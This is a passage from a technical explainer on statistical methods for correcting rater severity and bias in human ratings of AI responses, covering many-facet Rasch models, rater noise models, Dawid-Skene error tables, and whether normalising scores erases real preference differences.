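The left side is the log-odds of the higher score, in logits. At zero, the two scores are equally likely, and each additional logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. On the right, θ_i is the quality of response i, δ_c is the difficulty of criterion c, and ρ_j is the severity of rater j. The last term, τ_k, is a threshold, the quality at which an average rater using an average criterion is equally likely to give scores k − 1 and k.

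Suppose a scale has scores of 0, 1 and 2, with thresholds at −1 and +1. A response has a quality of 1, and the criterion's difficulty is 0. For a rater of average severity, the log-odds of a 1 over a 0 are 1 − (−1) = 2, so a 1 is 7.4 times as likely as a 0. The log-odds of a 2 over a 1 are 1 − 1 = 0, so those scores are equally likely. The three scores have relative weights of 1, 7.4 and 7.4, and dividing each weight by their sum gives the probability of that score. The table adds a lenient and a severe rater.

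| Rater's severity ρ | Chance of a 0 | Chance of a 1 | Chance of a 2 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.0% | 36.6% | 60.4% | 1.57 |
| 0 | 6.3% | 46.8% | 46.8% | 1.40 |
| +0.5 | 12.2% | 54.7% | 33.1% | 1.21 |

The severe rater's expected score is 0.36 points lower than the lenient rater's. If the response had a quality of 4, the same difference in severity would lower the expected score by only 0.05 points, because both raters would nearly always give it a 2. A straight line with a fixed offset would keep the difference in scores the same at every quality, and would predict scores above the top of the scale for very good responses.

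### Estimating everything at once

According to Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, a guide from the company that sells Linacre's software, the best estimates make the expected total score equal the observed total for every response, rater and criterion.

Suppose we know the thresholds and severities in the example. The lenient rater gives a new response a 2 and the severe rater gives it a 1, for a total of 3. If its quality were 1, the expected total would be 1.57 + 1.21 = 2.78, which is too low. Raising the quality to 1.32 brings the expected total to 3, so 1.32 is the estimate. If two severe raters had given the same scores, the estimate would be 1.77, and with two lenient raters it would be 0.77. In practice the severities and thresholds are also unknown, so the software starts with rough values for everything and adjusts them repeatedly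 until the expected totals match the observed ones.

If the lenient rater had given the 1 and the severe rater the 2, the estimate would still be 1.32. Once we know who rated a response, the estimate of its quality depends only on its total score, which statisticians call a sufficient statistic.

The method has no finite estimate for a response that gets the top score from everyone, because the expected score is always below the maximum. This matters for language models, since many of their answers get the top score on every criterion.

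The zero point is again a convention. Adding 1 to every response's quality and every rater's severity doesn't change any of the probabilities, so analysts usually set the average severity and the average difficulty to zero.

### Linkage

The model can separate severity from quality only if raters score some of the same responses. Suppose rater A from the earlier table gives R1 a 4 and R2 a 5, while rater B gives R3 a 3 and R4 a 4. The raters may be equally severe, with R1 and R2 one point better on average than R3 and R4. Or A may be three points more lenient, with R3 and R4 two points better on average. Both explanations predict these scores, and more scores without any shared responses wouldn't help us choose between them.

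Now B scores R2 as well and gives it a 2. A gave the same response a 5, so A is three points more lenient than B, and only the second explanation fits. We can also use R2 to compare R1 with R4, although no rater scored both.

That example has no random error. With real raters, one shared response gives a very rough comparison. If the lenient and severe raters in the Rasch example above both scored a single response, the estimated difference between their severities would have a standard error of about 2.4 logits. About 100 such responses would reduce it to 0.24. A longer scale or more criteria would provide more information per response.

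In the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), Eckes compares ways to assign ten candidates to four raters. If every rater scores every candidate, there are 40 rater-candidate pairings. If all four raters score one candidate and the other nine candidates get one rater each, there are only 13 pairings, but all the raters are still linked. A design with more pairings can fail to link all four raters if two of them share candidates only with each other and the other two do the same.

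Eckes's data came from 18 raters of TestDaF essays. Rater 06 scored two essays from each of the other 17 raters' sets. Without Rater 06, the raters would have split into three groups with no essays in common, and nobody could have compared severity between the groups. This required only 34 extra readings, but the comparisons depend on Rater 06 having applied the same standard to all 34 essays.

Raters don't need comparable samples, as they do for z-scores. The model uses whatever scores exist and doesn't fill in the missing ones.

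### Fair averages

Logits are hard to interpret, so analysts often convert the estimates back into scores. A response's fair average is the score the model predicts it would get from a rater of average severity on a criterion of average difficulty. In the example with scores of 2 and 1, the raw average is 1.5 whoever gave them, but the fair average is 1.65 if both raters were severe and 1.32 if both were lenient.

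Each rater also has a fair average, which is the score they would be expected to give an average response. It is more informative than the raw mean, as two raters show in the Council of Europe data, which use a scale from 2 to 5.

| Rater | Raw average | Fair average | Severity in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 10 | 3.48 | 3.94 | −1.02 |
| Rater 14 | 3.45 | 3.15 | 1.83 |

Raters 10 and 14 have almost identical raw averages, but Rater 10 was lenient and received weaker essays, while Rater 14 was severe and received stronger ones. Mean-centring would have treated them as equally severe.

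Among candidates whose raw average was 3.50, fair averages ranged from 3.04 to 4.09. Using fair averages would have changed the level awarded to 53 candidates (17.3%), moving 41 down and 12 up. One candidate received 3, 3 and 3 from a severe rater and 5, 5 and 4 from a lenient one. The severity and leniency largely cancelled out, so the candidate's raw average of 3.83 was close to the fair average of 3.88.

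As in Eckes's earlier data, the adjusted levels are uncertain. The adjustment would have moved another candidate up to the highest level, but that candidate's estimated proficiency was less than half a standard error above the boundary.

### Finding inconsistent raters

The adjustment assumes that each rater is about equally severe throughout. Fit statistics check this by comparing each score x with its expected value e, allowing for the variance w that the model predicts for that score:

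z = (x − e) / √w

outfit = average of z²

infit = sum of (x − e)² / sum of w

Both statistics should be near 1. A higher value means the rater's scores are more erratic than the model predicts, and a lower value means they vary less than it predicts.

Outfit is more sensitive than infit to single unexpected scores. Suppose the lenient rater gives a 1 to a response with a quality of 4. The expected score is 1.97 and the variance is 0.029, so z² is about 33. If the rater has given 100 scores, this one raises outfit by 0.33, but it raises infit by only 0.03 if the other scores have variances of about 0.3. A rater with high outfit and normal infit may have made a few slips, whereas high infit suggests a more general problem.

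Linacre suggests accepting fit values from 0.5 to 1.5, and other researchers prefer 0.7 to 1.3. All 18 essay raters fell within the wider range, though two were near its upper limit. Fit does not measure severity. The most lenient rater had an infit of 0.94 because that rater was predictably lenient.

Low values are harder to interpret. They can indicate central tendency or halo, but the Council of Europe chapter notes that unsure raters who work in pairs may consult each other. Their scores then look unusually orderly, although the second adds little information.

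### Raters with their own thresholds

The basic model has one set of thresholds for everyone, so it can't represent a rater who overuses the middle of the scale. A common extension replaces τ_k with τ_jk, which gives each rater separate thresholds. Myford and Wolfe call this a hybrid model.

To see what the thresholds mean, write the equation for a 1 over a 0, and subtract the equation for a 2 over a 1. Quality, difficulty and severity all cancel, leaving

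ln(P_1² / (P_0 P_2)) = τ_j2 − τ_j1

The left side grows as the middle score becomes more likely relative to the two ends. Wide spacing between thresholds therefore indicates central tendency, and narrow spacing indicates extreme responding. The probabilities for the response with a quality of 1 and a rater of average severity are as follows.

| Thresholds | Chance of a 0 | Chance of a 1 | Chance of a 2 |
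|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 9.0% | 24.5% | 66.5% |
| −1 and +1 | 6.3% | 46.8% | 46.8% |
| −3 and +3 | 1.6% | 86.7% | 11.7% |

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish give both interpretations. They first write that thresholds are closer together for raters who avoid the high and low categories, and further apart for raters who use the whole scale. They then write that a large standard deviation among a rater's thresholds indicates central tendency, which agrees with the equation. The first description can be partly right when there are seven categories. A rater who divides scores evenly between 3, 4 and 5 may have two inner thresholds close together, but the outer thresholds will be far away, so the standard deviation is still large.

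Estimating extra thresholds requires more data. Linacre's rule of thumb is at least 10 observations per category, so a seven-point scale needs at least 70 scores from each rater, and more if the rater seldom uses some categories. If a rater has given only one or two 3s, the thresholds on either side of 3 will be very uncertain, and chance alone can make their spacing look wide.

### When severity depends on the response

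A single severity can also hide differences in how a rater treats different kinds of response. Suppose a rater is one logit too severe about poetry and one logit too lenient about code. With equal numbers of each, the estimated severity is about zero, and the model makes no correction. This is called differential rater functioning. To look for it, analysts add a term for a rater j and a group of responses g:

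ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ_i − δ_c − ρ_j − φ_jg − τ_k

In this version, φ_jg is positive if the rater is more severe than usual with that group. The groups can be topics, authors, criteria or periods of time. If a rater's standard changes after feedback, the analyst can also treat that person as two raters, one before and one after.

Eckes's 18 essay raters showed the same pattern as the raters in his earlier study. Their scores differed significantly from what their overall severity predicted in 18.5% of rater-criterion combinations, but in only 3.9% of rater-candidate combinations, which is about what chance would produce.

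Eckes also tested whether individual raters favoured women or men and found no evidence that they did. But women scored 0.66 logits higher than men, and this test can't show how much of that gap was bias. If every rater favoured women by the same amount, the model could not distinguish that bias from better writing. Eckes considered the gap plausible because earlier research had found that women wrote slightly better on average, though that finding supports the direction of the gap more than its size.

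The same problem arises if all of a developer's annotators overrate confident answers. Their scores will fit the model well, and the model will overestimate the quality of those answers.

### Should the data fit the model?

When data fit the model poorly, supporters of Rasch measurement usually question the data, whereas most statisticians would change the model. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) describes this principle as requiring the data to fit the model, so that a poor fit reveals something about the raters, the criteria or the quality being measured. Winsteps goes further, describing scores that don't fit as a distorted picture of that quality.

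The argument for this position concerns fair comparison. If one rater scores two responses on the same criterion, the difference between their log-odds is

(θ_1 − δ_c − ρ_j − τ_k) − (θ_2 − δ_c − ρ_j − τ_k) = θ_1 − θ_2

No rater term remains, so the comparison is the same for any rater. If each rater also has a slope a_j, as in the earlier straight-line model, the difference becomes a_j(θ_1 − θ_2), which depends on the rater. One rater may not even be consistently more severe than another, because one may be stricter about good responses and the other about bad ones.

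Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, contrasts this prescriptive approach with a descriptive one that allows more general models. The descriptive objection is that raters differ in how sharply they distinguish good responses from bad, and a model without the slope can't represent those differences. The simple model also gives a careless rater's 2 as much weight as a careful rater's, as the example with swapped scores shows, whereas other models give more weight to reliable raters.

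Removing raters who fit the model badly is also risky because, like the audits described earlier, it can exclude annotators who consistently value something most others don't, along with careless ones.

The comparison between responses is independent of the rater only if the model fits. The AIMS chapter notes that a person's response probability can't be observed directly, because each person usually responds to each item only once. For annotators, this means the model assumes that logits are equal steps in quality, and the scores can't show this directly.

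### Measuring hate speech

The most ambitious use of the model on crowd annotations is the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which has 50,070 social media comments and 11,143 annotators (Sachdeva and Boudol). Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) explain how they built it in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*. They wanted to score each comment on a continuous scale from supportive speech to calls for genocide, because an insult and a death threat get the same label when the only choice is whether a comment is hate speech.

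They divided the concept into ten questions, which serve as the criteria. The questions asked about sentiment, respect, insult, humiliation, status, attacking or defending a group, dehumanisation, violence, genocide, and whether the comment was hate speech. Clear insults are much more common than calls for genocide, so the model can use questions like the one about insult to tell mild comments apart and questions like the one about genocide to tell severe comments apart.

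The way comments were assigned made it possible to estimate each worker's severity. Each worker rated 20 ordinary comments and six chosen from a small reference set to cover the range from supportive to genocidal. Four workers rated each ordinary comment. The reference set linked thousands of workers who would otherwise have rated few comments in common, and it ensured that nobody saw only mild or only extreme comments.

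Kennedy and colleagues allowed raters to disagree, since the model predicts different scores for the same comment when one rater is stricter than another. Each rater still had to be consistent, so the researchers removed low-quality raters in several rounds, based on how well their ratings fit the model. A high score means more hateful, so a "severe" rater in this corpus is one who is reluctant to call a comment hateful.

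They also merged answer options that didn't work as intended. Most questions began with five options, but the final scale has only two for violence, genocide and several others. Some of the original thresholds were out of order. If the threshold between 1 and 2 is lower than the one between 0 and 1, a score of 1 is not the most likely score at any level of quality, which suggests that raters aren't using it as a distinct step. Researchers disagree about how serious this is, because the model doesn't mathematically require ordered thresholds.

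In Kennedy and colleagues' examples, the scores for hateful comments rose in the expected order, from 0.90 for a biased comment to 2.69 for a genocidal one. At the other end, the order didn't match their theory, which placed counterspeech, or speech that argues against hate, furthest from hate speech. The counterspeech example scored −0.82, while a merely supportive comment scored −2.99. A comment that defends a group often has to mention the attack on it, and this may have affected how workers answered.

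The ten answers also contain less information than ten independent ones would. The ratings for violence and genocide correlated at 0.93, while the lowest correlation between any two questions was 0.31. If a worker who sees a threat answers both questions from the same impression, the model counts that impression as two pieces of evidence and overstates the precision of the comment's score.

Kennedy and colleagues describe the resulting scores as free of the raters' biases. The method can remove stable differences in severity, but a rater may be strict about insults to one group and lenient about insults to another. Sachdeva, Barreto and von Vacano (2022) studied annotators' sensitivity to identity in a later case study, *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*.

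### Did human feedback really produce the best summaries?

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the version with rater-specific thresholds to ratings that OpenAI had collected for news summaries. The data contain 6,312 ratings from 15 raters, who scored coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, which the researchers call policies. Most were language models trained in different ways, but one consisted of human-written summaries and another of the first three sentences of each article.

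T5, which was trained on example summaries rather than human feedback, had the highest raw average rating of any model. After the Rasch adjustment, two models trained on human feedback ranked above every other model, including T5, and above the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that the raw rankings were misleading and that some models looked strong only because lenient raters had scored them.

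This result would matter because a developer who relied on the raw averages would have chosen the wrong model. But the analysis has several weaknesses. The most serious is that the researchers fitted a separate Rasch model for each policy, so each fit has its own zero point. Suppose two policies are equally good, but the first policy's raters are one logit more severe on average. If each fit sets its own average rater to zero, the first policy will come out one logit worse. The adjustment removes differences between raters within a policy, but not the difference between the two groups of raters.

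Estimates from separate fits can be compared only if the fits share a common scale. When Sachdeva and Boudol compared two fits of the hate speech scale, they first shifted one so that the sentiment question had the same difficulty in both. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish don't describe a similar step for their 19 fits.

The size of a logit can also differ between fits. On the three-point scale used above, an average score of 1.5 corresponds to a quality of 1.27 if the thresholds are at −1 and +1, but 3.01 if they are at −3 and +3. A policy with good raw scores therefore gets a higher estimate when its raters seem to show central tendency. One of the two winning policies had ratings from Rater 10, whose thresholds were unusually far apart. The higher estimate is appropriate if Rater 10 really avoided the ends of the scale, but it is an error if the thresholds were far apart because of sparse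 data.

The data may be too sparse. Raters averaged about 22 ratings per policy, or about 89 scores if each rating covers all four criteria. Most raters seldom used the lower categories, so some thresholds must be estimated from very few scores. Few summaries linked the raters, too. Many had only one rater, and 371 had at least two, or about 20 per policy. If all 15 raters scored a policy, connecting them would take at least 14 summaries with two raters each, so many comparisons between raters would depend on one or two summaries. Two raters who scored different summaries of the same article aren't linked in this way, because the summaries may differ in quality.

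The explanation about lenient raters also fits poorly with how OpenAI collected the ratings. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a lenient rater would raise every policy's average by a similar amount and leave the ranking mostly unchanged. Part of the change in ranking also appeared before any correction for raters, when the researchers fitted a simpler model with no rater terms and one of the human-feedback policies rose from third among the models to second.

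Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their results a proof of concept and report that they could not estimate a joint model with a separate term for each policy. This is probably because every summary belongs to exactly one policy, so raising a policy's term by one logit and lowering the quality of all its summaries by one logit changes no prediction. A joint model could instead leave out the policy term, give each rater one severity for all 19 policies, and average the estimated quality of each policy's summaries afterwards. All 371 shared summaries would then help to link the 15 raters, and the policies would be on one scale. If the two human-feedback models still ranked first, the case for the new ranking would be much stronger.

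## What other models estimate quality and rater bias together?

The basic many-facet Rasch model lets raters differ in severity but gives a careless rater's scores as much weight as a careful rater's. Other models let raters differ in more ways, but estimating each additional difference takes more data.

### Offset and noise

Researchers who ask viewers to score video quality often use a model with two numbers per rater. Li, Bampis and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments*, write it as

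y_ij = q_i + b_j + v_j e_ij

The offset b_j has the same meaning as before, and v_j is the typical size of the rater's random error. The term e_ij is random, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The model assumes that every rater has a slope of 1.

One way to fit it is to alternate between estimating the raters and the responses:

1. Start with each response's average score as its quality, and each rater's average distance from those qualities as the offset.
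2. Subtract quality and offset from every score. The standard deviation of what remains for each rater is v_j.
3. Re-estimate each response's quality as a weighted average of its scores minus the raters' offsets, with weights of 1/v_j².
4. Re-estimate the offsets, and repeat from step 2 until the qualities stop changing.

Suppose rater P joins raters A, B and C from the earlier table and scores R1 to R4 as 5, 3, 5 and 3. The offsets are 1.5 for A, −1.5 for B and 0 for C and P. They stay the same throughout because every rater scored all four.

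| | Noise: A and B | Noise: C | Noise: P | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 3.25 | 3.50 | 4.50 | 4.75 |
| Round 1 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 1.29 | 2.83 | 3.71 | 4.29 | 5.17 |
| Round 2 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 1.61 | 2.72 | 3.69 | 4.31 | 5.28 |

P's share of the weight falls from 25% at the start to 4% in the first round and 1% in the second. The estimated gap between R1 and R4 grows from 1.5 to 2.6 points, closer to the true gap of 3.

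If we continue, the estimates approach 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5, which have the right spacing. But A and B agree perfectly once we remove their offsets, so their estimated noise shrinks to zero and C's scores get no weight. The result is correct only because A and B happen to be right. The model can fit any single rater perfectly by setting the qualities equal to that rater's scores minus the offset, and the likelihood grows without limit as that rater's noise approaches zero. A developer with only three or four raters should therefore set a minimum for the noise, or use a prior that makes tiny values unlikely.

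Li and colleagues tested the model on 22 datasets. On a measure that penalises extra parameters, it fitted every dataset better than plain averages and two older standard methods did. In one dataset, a software fault had scrambled four viewers' scores. The older rule for rejecting unreliable viewers caught only three, while the model estimated high noise levels for all four. According to *zrec robust recovery of mean and percentile opinion scores*, the International Telecommunication Union now includes the procedure in two of its recommendations for video testing.

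The advantage depends on errors being concentrated in certain raters. In *Recover Subjective Quality Scores from Noisy Measurements*, Li and Bampis (2016) replaced individual scores at random, regardless of rater, and an earlier version of the model did no better than simpler methods. The model's error bars can also be too narrow. In Li and colleagues' simulations, intervals meant to contain the true quality 95% of the time did so 92–94% of the time for 21 of the 22 datasets, but only 68% of the time for the other.

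Conference reviews are a harder case, since each paper has few reviewers and each reviewer sees few papers. Calibration models for reviews use the same equation but usually assume that all reviewers are equally noisy, and put a bell-curve prior on the offsets, which shrinks them. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence used a model of this kind to revisit the 2014 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. They attributed about half of the variation in quality scores to reviewers' subjective opinions of particular papers. Correcting offsets can't remove that half. If the other half reflects the paper, an average of three reviews has a reliability of 0.75:

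3 × 0.5 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 0.75

### Slopes and categories

Fotio Tiotsop, Servetti and Masala (2026), in *CrowdRMLE*, object that an offset and a noise level don't capture how a rater uses each score on the scale. Uto and Ueno, in *A generalized many-facet Rasch model and its Bayesian estimation*, give each rater a severity, a slope and a separate set of thresholds. With the notation adapted, the log-odds of a score of k rather than k − 1 are

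ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = a_j α_c (θ_i − δ_c − ρ_j − τ_jk)

This is the Rasch model with rater-specific thresholds, except that the log-odds are multiplied by the rater's slope a_j and the criterion's slope α_c. In Uto and Ueno's data, θ_i is a student's writing ability and c is one of four essay tasks. The 34 students scored one another's essays from 1 to 5. Their estimated slopes as raters ranged from 0.46 to 1.76, so the same difference in ability changed the log-odds almost four times as much for the rater with the highest slope as for the rater with the lowest.

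Ten other students were told to score the essays in particular ways. The model estimated high severity for the two who were told to be strict and low severity for the one told to be lenient. But three students who had to grade each essay after reading it for at most 15 seconds didn't turn out to be inconsistent, so a low slope is not a reliable sign of haste.

Uto and Ueno then estimated the original students' abilities repeatedly from small random samples of their ratings, and checked how well the estimates correlated.

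| Method | 5 ratings per student | 10 ratings per student |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.597 | 0.723 |
| Rasch model with rater-specific thresholds | 0.617 | 0.764 |
| Generalised model | 0.651 | 0.774 |

With five ratings, the generalised model's gain over simply averaging them was about what one or two extra ratings would have given. This may overstate the benefit, because the researchers had already estimated the raters' characteristics from all the ratings. A developer with only five ratings per response wouldn't have that information.

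### A full error table for each rater

All these models assume ordered scores, but the model in Dawid and Skene (1979), *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, does not. It assumes that each response has one true category and gives each rater j a table of probabilities π_j(k, l), the chance that the rater answers l when the true category is k.

The algorithm alternates between two steps. The first uses the current error tables to calculate how likely each category is to be the true one for each response:

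P(truth is k) ∝ p_k × product over raters of π_j(k, y_ij)

Here p_k is the overall share of responses in category k. The second step recalculates the shares and the error tables, weighting each response by those probabilities.

Suppose 20% of answers are harmful. Rater S flags 90% of the harmful answers and 30% of the harmless ones, while rater T flags 60% and 2%. If only S flags an answer, it has a 23% chance of being harmful. If only T flags it, the chance is 52%. A majority vote would treat both cases as ties. In the second step, the answer flagged only by S counts as 0.23 of a harmful answer and 0.77 of a harmless one.

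This works well for categories such as types of harm, where a rater may often confuse two particular types. It is inefficient for ordered scores. On a seven-point scale, the model has to estimate 42 separate probabilities per rater, and it can't use a rater's habit of giving a 5 to responses that deserve a 6 to estimate how they score responses that deserve a 5. A rater who has scored 200 responses has scored only about 29 in each true category on average, and probably fewer at the ends of the scale.

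The method also needs at least three raters. With two raters and two categories, there are five unknowns: two error rates per rater and the share of harmful answers. But the four combinations of ratings provide only three independent frequencies. Three raters provide seven independent frequencies for seven unknowns, which is just enough if the raters' errors are independent. Even then, the model fits equally well if the meanings of "harmful" and "harmless" are swapped throughout, so the developer has to assume that most raters are better than chance.

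### Several ratings of the same response

Suppose a developer wants to know how good a model is on average, and has four people rate each of five responses. The 20 ratings aren't independent evidence about the model, because all four ratings of an unusually good response will be high. A Rasch model with a term for the model's ability but none for the individual response treats them as independent. Uto and Ueno's model also treats several ratings of one essay as independent.

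If responses vary around the model's average with a variance of 1, and raters' errors also have a variance of 1, the standard error of the model's average should be

√(1/5 + 1/20) = 0.50

Treating the ratings as independent gives a standard error of √(2/20) = 0.32. Adding raters would reduce that figure towards zero, but the true standard error can't fall below 0.45 without more responses.

The hierarchical rater model, which Patz and colleagues proposed in 2002, adds the missing level. Song, LeBeau and Lee (2021), in *Rater Effects and Double Scoring in IRT Proficiency Estimation*, describe how it works. The ability of the person or model determines the probability that a response deserves each score, called its ideal rating η. The rater then gives score k with a probability proportional to

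exp(−(k − η − φ_j)² / (2ψ_j²))

Here φ_j is the rater's offset and ψ_j is their noise. If a response deserves a 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, a rater with an offset of −0.6 and noise of 0.7 gives it a 3 about 48% of the time and a 4 about 40% of the time. Because the offset is the same at every level, this version can't represent a rater who lowers good scores and raises bad ones.

In Song and colleagues' simulations, this model estimated ability more accurately than one that ignored rater effects. However, they used the hierarchical model itself to generate the scores that had rater effects, which gave it an advantage. Uto and Ueno also point out that the model has to estimate more ideal ratings as the number of responses grows, which can make the estimates less accurate. The extra level is most useful for comparing models or people. A developer who only wants a score for each response doesn't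 need to estimate the ability of the model that wrote it.

### Groups with different views

The models described so far assume that all raters measure the same quality. *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* (Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues, 2026) allows groups of raters to measure different qualities. In its data, ten annotators judged whether each of 3,000 Italian social media comments about immigration was racist. Individual annotators flagged between 379 and 1,575 comments.

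The probability that annotator j flags comment i is

P(flag) = Φ(λ_j θ_ig − γ_j)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and θ_ig is the comment's position on the scale of group g, the annotator's group. The slope λ_j and threshold γ_j are specific to each annotator. The model estimates both the number of groups and their members, using a Dirichlet process prior, which allows new groups when the data support them.

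The model found one group of six annotators and another of four. Annotators in the same group could differ greatly in strictness. For a comment one standard deviation above average on the second group's scale, one member had a 44% chance of flagging it and another had a 94% chance. Comparing annotators by how many comments they flagged would have separated these two, although the model found that they judged comments on the same scale.

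The two scales had a correlation of 0.60. If both follow bell curves, about 30% of comments are above average on one and below average on the other. Comments the groups disagreed on tended to use more political language, which suggests that the groups differ on when political opinion becomes racism.

The finding of two groups among ten people is tentative, though. The annotators had similar backgrounds, and Cucco and colleagues report that allowing the scales to correlate improved the fit, but they don't report how much worse a single scale would have fitted. Each annotator also made 3,000 judgments. With a hundred each, it would be much harder to distinguish a group from a few people who happened to disagree with the others.

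### Choosing a model

Like the basic Rasch model, the models with offsets or severities need raters to score some of the same responses. If two groups of raters have no responses in common, a prior that both groups are equally severe on average still allows a comparison between them, but the result depends on that assumption. The assumption is reasonable if the developer assigned raters to the groups at random, but risky if one group consists of specialists.

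| Model | How raters differ | Numbers per rater on a seven-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Basic many-facet Rasch | Severity | 1 |
| Offset and noise | Offset, noise | 2 |
| Hierarchical rater model | Offset, noise | 2 |
| Generalised many-facet | Severity, slope, thresholds | 7 |
| Dawid and Skene | Every type of error | 42 |

As with calibration sets, about 100 scores per rater are usually enough to estimate an offset precisely. Slopes and thresholds need more. In Uto and Ueno's simulations, where a typical slope was 1, the average error in a rater's slope was 0.39 with 90 scores per rater and 0.13 with 500. These simulations were favourable because the model and its priors matched the process that generated the data. Each response also needs enough ratings, however many scores each rater gives. Even if the offsets are known perfectly, three raters whose noise has a standard deviation of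 1 point leave a standard error of 0.58 points in the estimate of a response's quality.

A developer with ordered scores could start by estimating each rater's offset and noise, shrinking both estimates if raters have given fewer than about 50 scores. With a few hundred scores per rater, slopes and thresholds are worth trying. Dawid and Skene's model is a better choice for unordered categories with at least three raters per response. The hierarchical model is a better choice for comparing systems when several people rate each response. Modeling separate groups of raters is worth considering if some raters consistently disagree with the others in the same direction about the same kinds of response.

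To check whether a more complex model is worthwhile, the developer can hide a tenth of the scores, fit both models to the rest and compare how well they predict the hidden ones. If they predict about equally well, the simpler model is safer. Like the Rasch model's fit statistics, this test can't detect a bias that all the raters share.

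## Does correcting for scale use erase real differences in preference?

A rater who averages 3 out of 7 may have strict standards for a 5, or may really dislike the responses. Correcting for severity assumes that the rater is strict. If the rater actually dislikes the responses, adding two points to every score removes that opinion from the data.

To see why scores alone can't settle this, split the rater's offset into two parts:

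y_ij = q_i + v_j + s_j + e_ij

Here v_j is how much rater j likes the responses in general, compared with other raters, and s_j is the rater's habit of giving high or low numbers. Adding 1 to v_j and subtracting 1 from s_j leaves every predicted score the same, so more ratings improve the estimate of their sum but can't separate the two. The slope has the same problem because it is the strength of the rater's preferences multiplied by how far the rater stretches the scale. A rater who cares twice as much but stretches the scale half as far gives the same scores.

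Asking raters to choose between responses doesn't help either. *Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* points out that people's choices alone don't show how strong one person's preferences are compared with another's.

Riley and colleagues describe two professional translators who marked errors in the same translations and produced very different distributions of scores. The researchers suspected that one translator was harsher and treated as major the errors that the other treated as minor. But a translator may call an error major because it would mislead a reader. Z-scoring reduces the influence of that judgment along with any habit of harshness.

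### When the level matters

Removing a rater's offset does no harm if the developer only wants to know which response the rater likes best, since the order stays the same. But it matters if the developer uses the score to decide whether a response is acceptable.

Suppose a developer will show users a medical answer only if it scores at least 4 out of 7. If a rater scores three answers 1, 2 and 3, mean-centring turns these scores into −1, 0 and 1, so the developer can't tell that all three scored below 4.

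Harm ratings are often used to make decisions of this kind. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from a set of harm ratings, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts.

### When one rater cares much more

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo rate two responses, X and Y, from 0 to 100.

| Rater | X | Y | X after z-scoring | Y after z-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
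| Ana | 52 | 48 | +1 | −1 |
| Ben | 52 | 48 | +1 | −1 |
| Cleo | 10 | 90 | −1 | +1 |
| Total | 114 | 186 | +1 | −1 |

Y wins on raw scores, and X wins after z-scoring. Dividing by each rater's standard deviation causes the reversal. Ana prefers X by 4 points and Cleo prefers Y by 80, but after the division both preferences equal 2 standard deviations. Subtracting each rater's mean doesn't contribute, because it lowers that rater's scores for X and Y equally.

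With only two responses, z-scoring amounts to a majority vote. Asking the raters which response is better would therefore also give X a 2–1 win, without recording how strongly Cleo disagreed.

Whether X should win depends on why Cleo's scores are so far apart. She may be a nurse who noticed that X recommends a dangerous dose. Or she may score everything either 10 or 90, in which case her 80-point gap could mean no more than Ana's 4-point gap.

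Her other ratings can help. Suppose all three raters have scored hundreds of other responses, and the developer divides each rater's scores by their standard deviation over all of them. If that standard deviation is 25 points for everyone, Cleo's preference becomes 3.2 standard deviations and Ana's and Ben's become 0.16 each, so Y wins easily. X wins only if Cleo's standard deviation is more than ten times theirs.

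In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord call these two approaches narrow and broad. Narrow methods put people on a common scale separately for each decision, while broad methods do so across all the decisions those people might face. The philosophers prefer broad methods, mainly because narrow ones can't reflect that a decision matters more to one person than to another.

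Narrow methods can also produce cyclic rankings. Suppose one rater ranks three responses P, Q, R from best to worst, another ranks them Q, R, P, and a third ranks them R, P, Q. If the developer z-scores each pair separately, P beats Q, Q beats R and R beats P, each by two raters to one.

Broad methods still give every rater the same overall spread, so they scale down someone who really does care more about everything.

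### Should everyone have an equal say?

Economists and philosophers have long debated how to compare utility between people, where utility is a number that represents a person's preferences. One approach gives your best option a utility of 1 and your worst a utility of 0, then uses gambles to measure the options in between. If you would be equally happy with getting an option for sure or with a 70% chance of your best option and a 30% chance of your worst, that option has a utility of 0.7.

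Relative utilitarianism adds up these utilities and picks the option with the highest total. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, showed that it is the only rule that satisfies a weakened version of the economist Kenneth Arrow's conditions for collective decisions. Arrow required a group's choice between two options to depend only on how each person ranks those two. Dhillon and Mertens dropped the part of this condition that rules out using the strength of preferences. They argue that we can tell whether one person's preference is stronger than another's only by looking at how both people compare the options with other alternatives, which is why Cleo's other ratings matter. The drawback is that adding or removing other responses can change which of X and Y wins, much as deleting one translation system's scores changed the order of the others.

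The axioms don't show that everyone's preferences are equally strong. In *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, Karni and Weymark (2024) acknowledge that comparing people on this scale is a normative judgment. It treats people as equally capable of well-being even if they aren't.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three claims that someone who equalises scales might be making. Applied to ratings, these are that raters care equally, that raters deserve equal influence even if some care more, and that there is no fact about who cares more but the developer needs some common scale. A developer who wants to give raters an equal vote can rely on the second claim, but predicting how satisfied users will be requires the first, which is much harder to defend.

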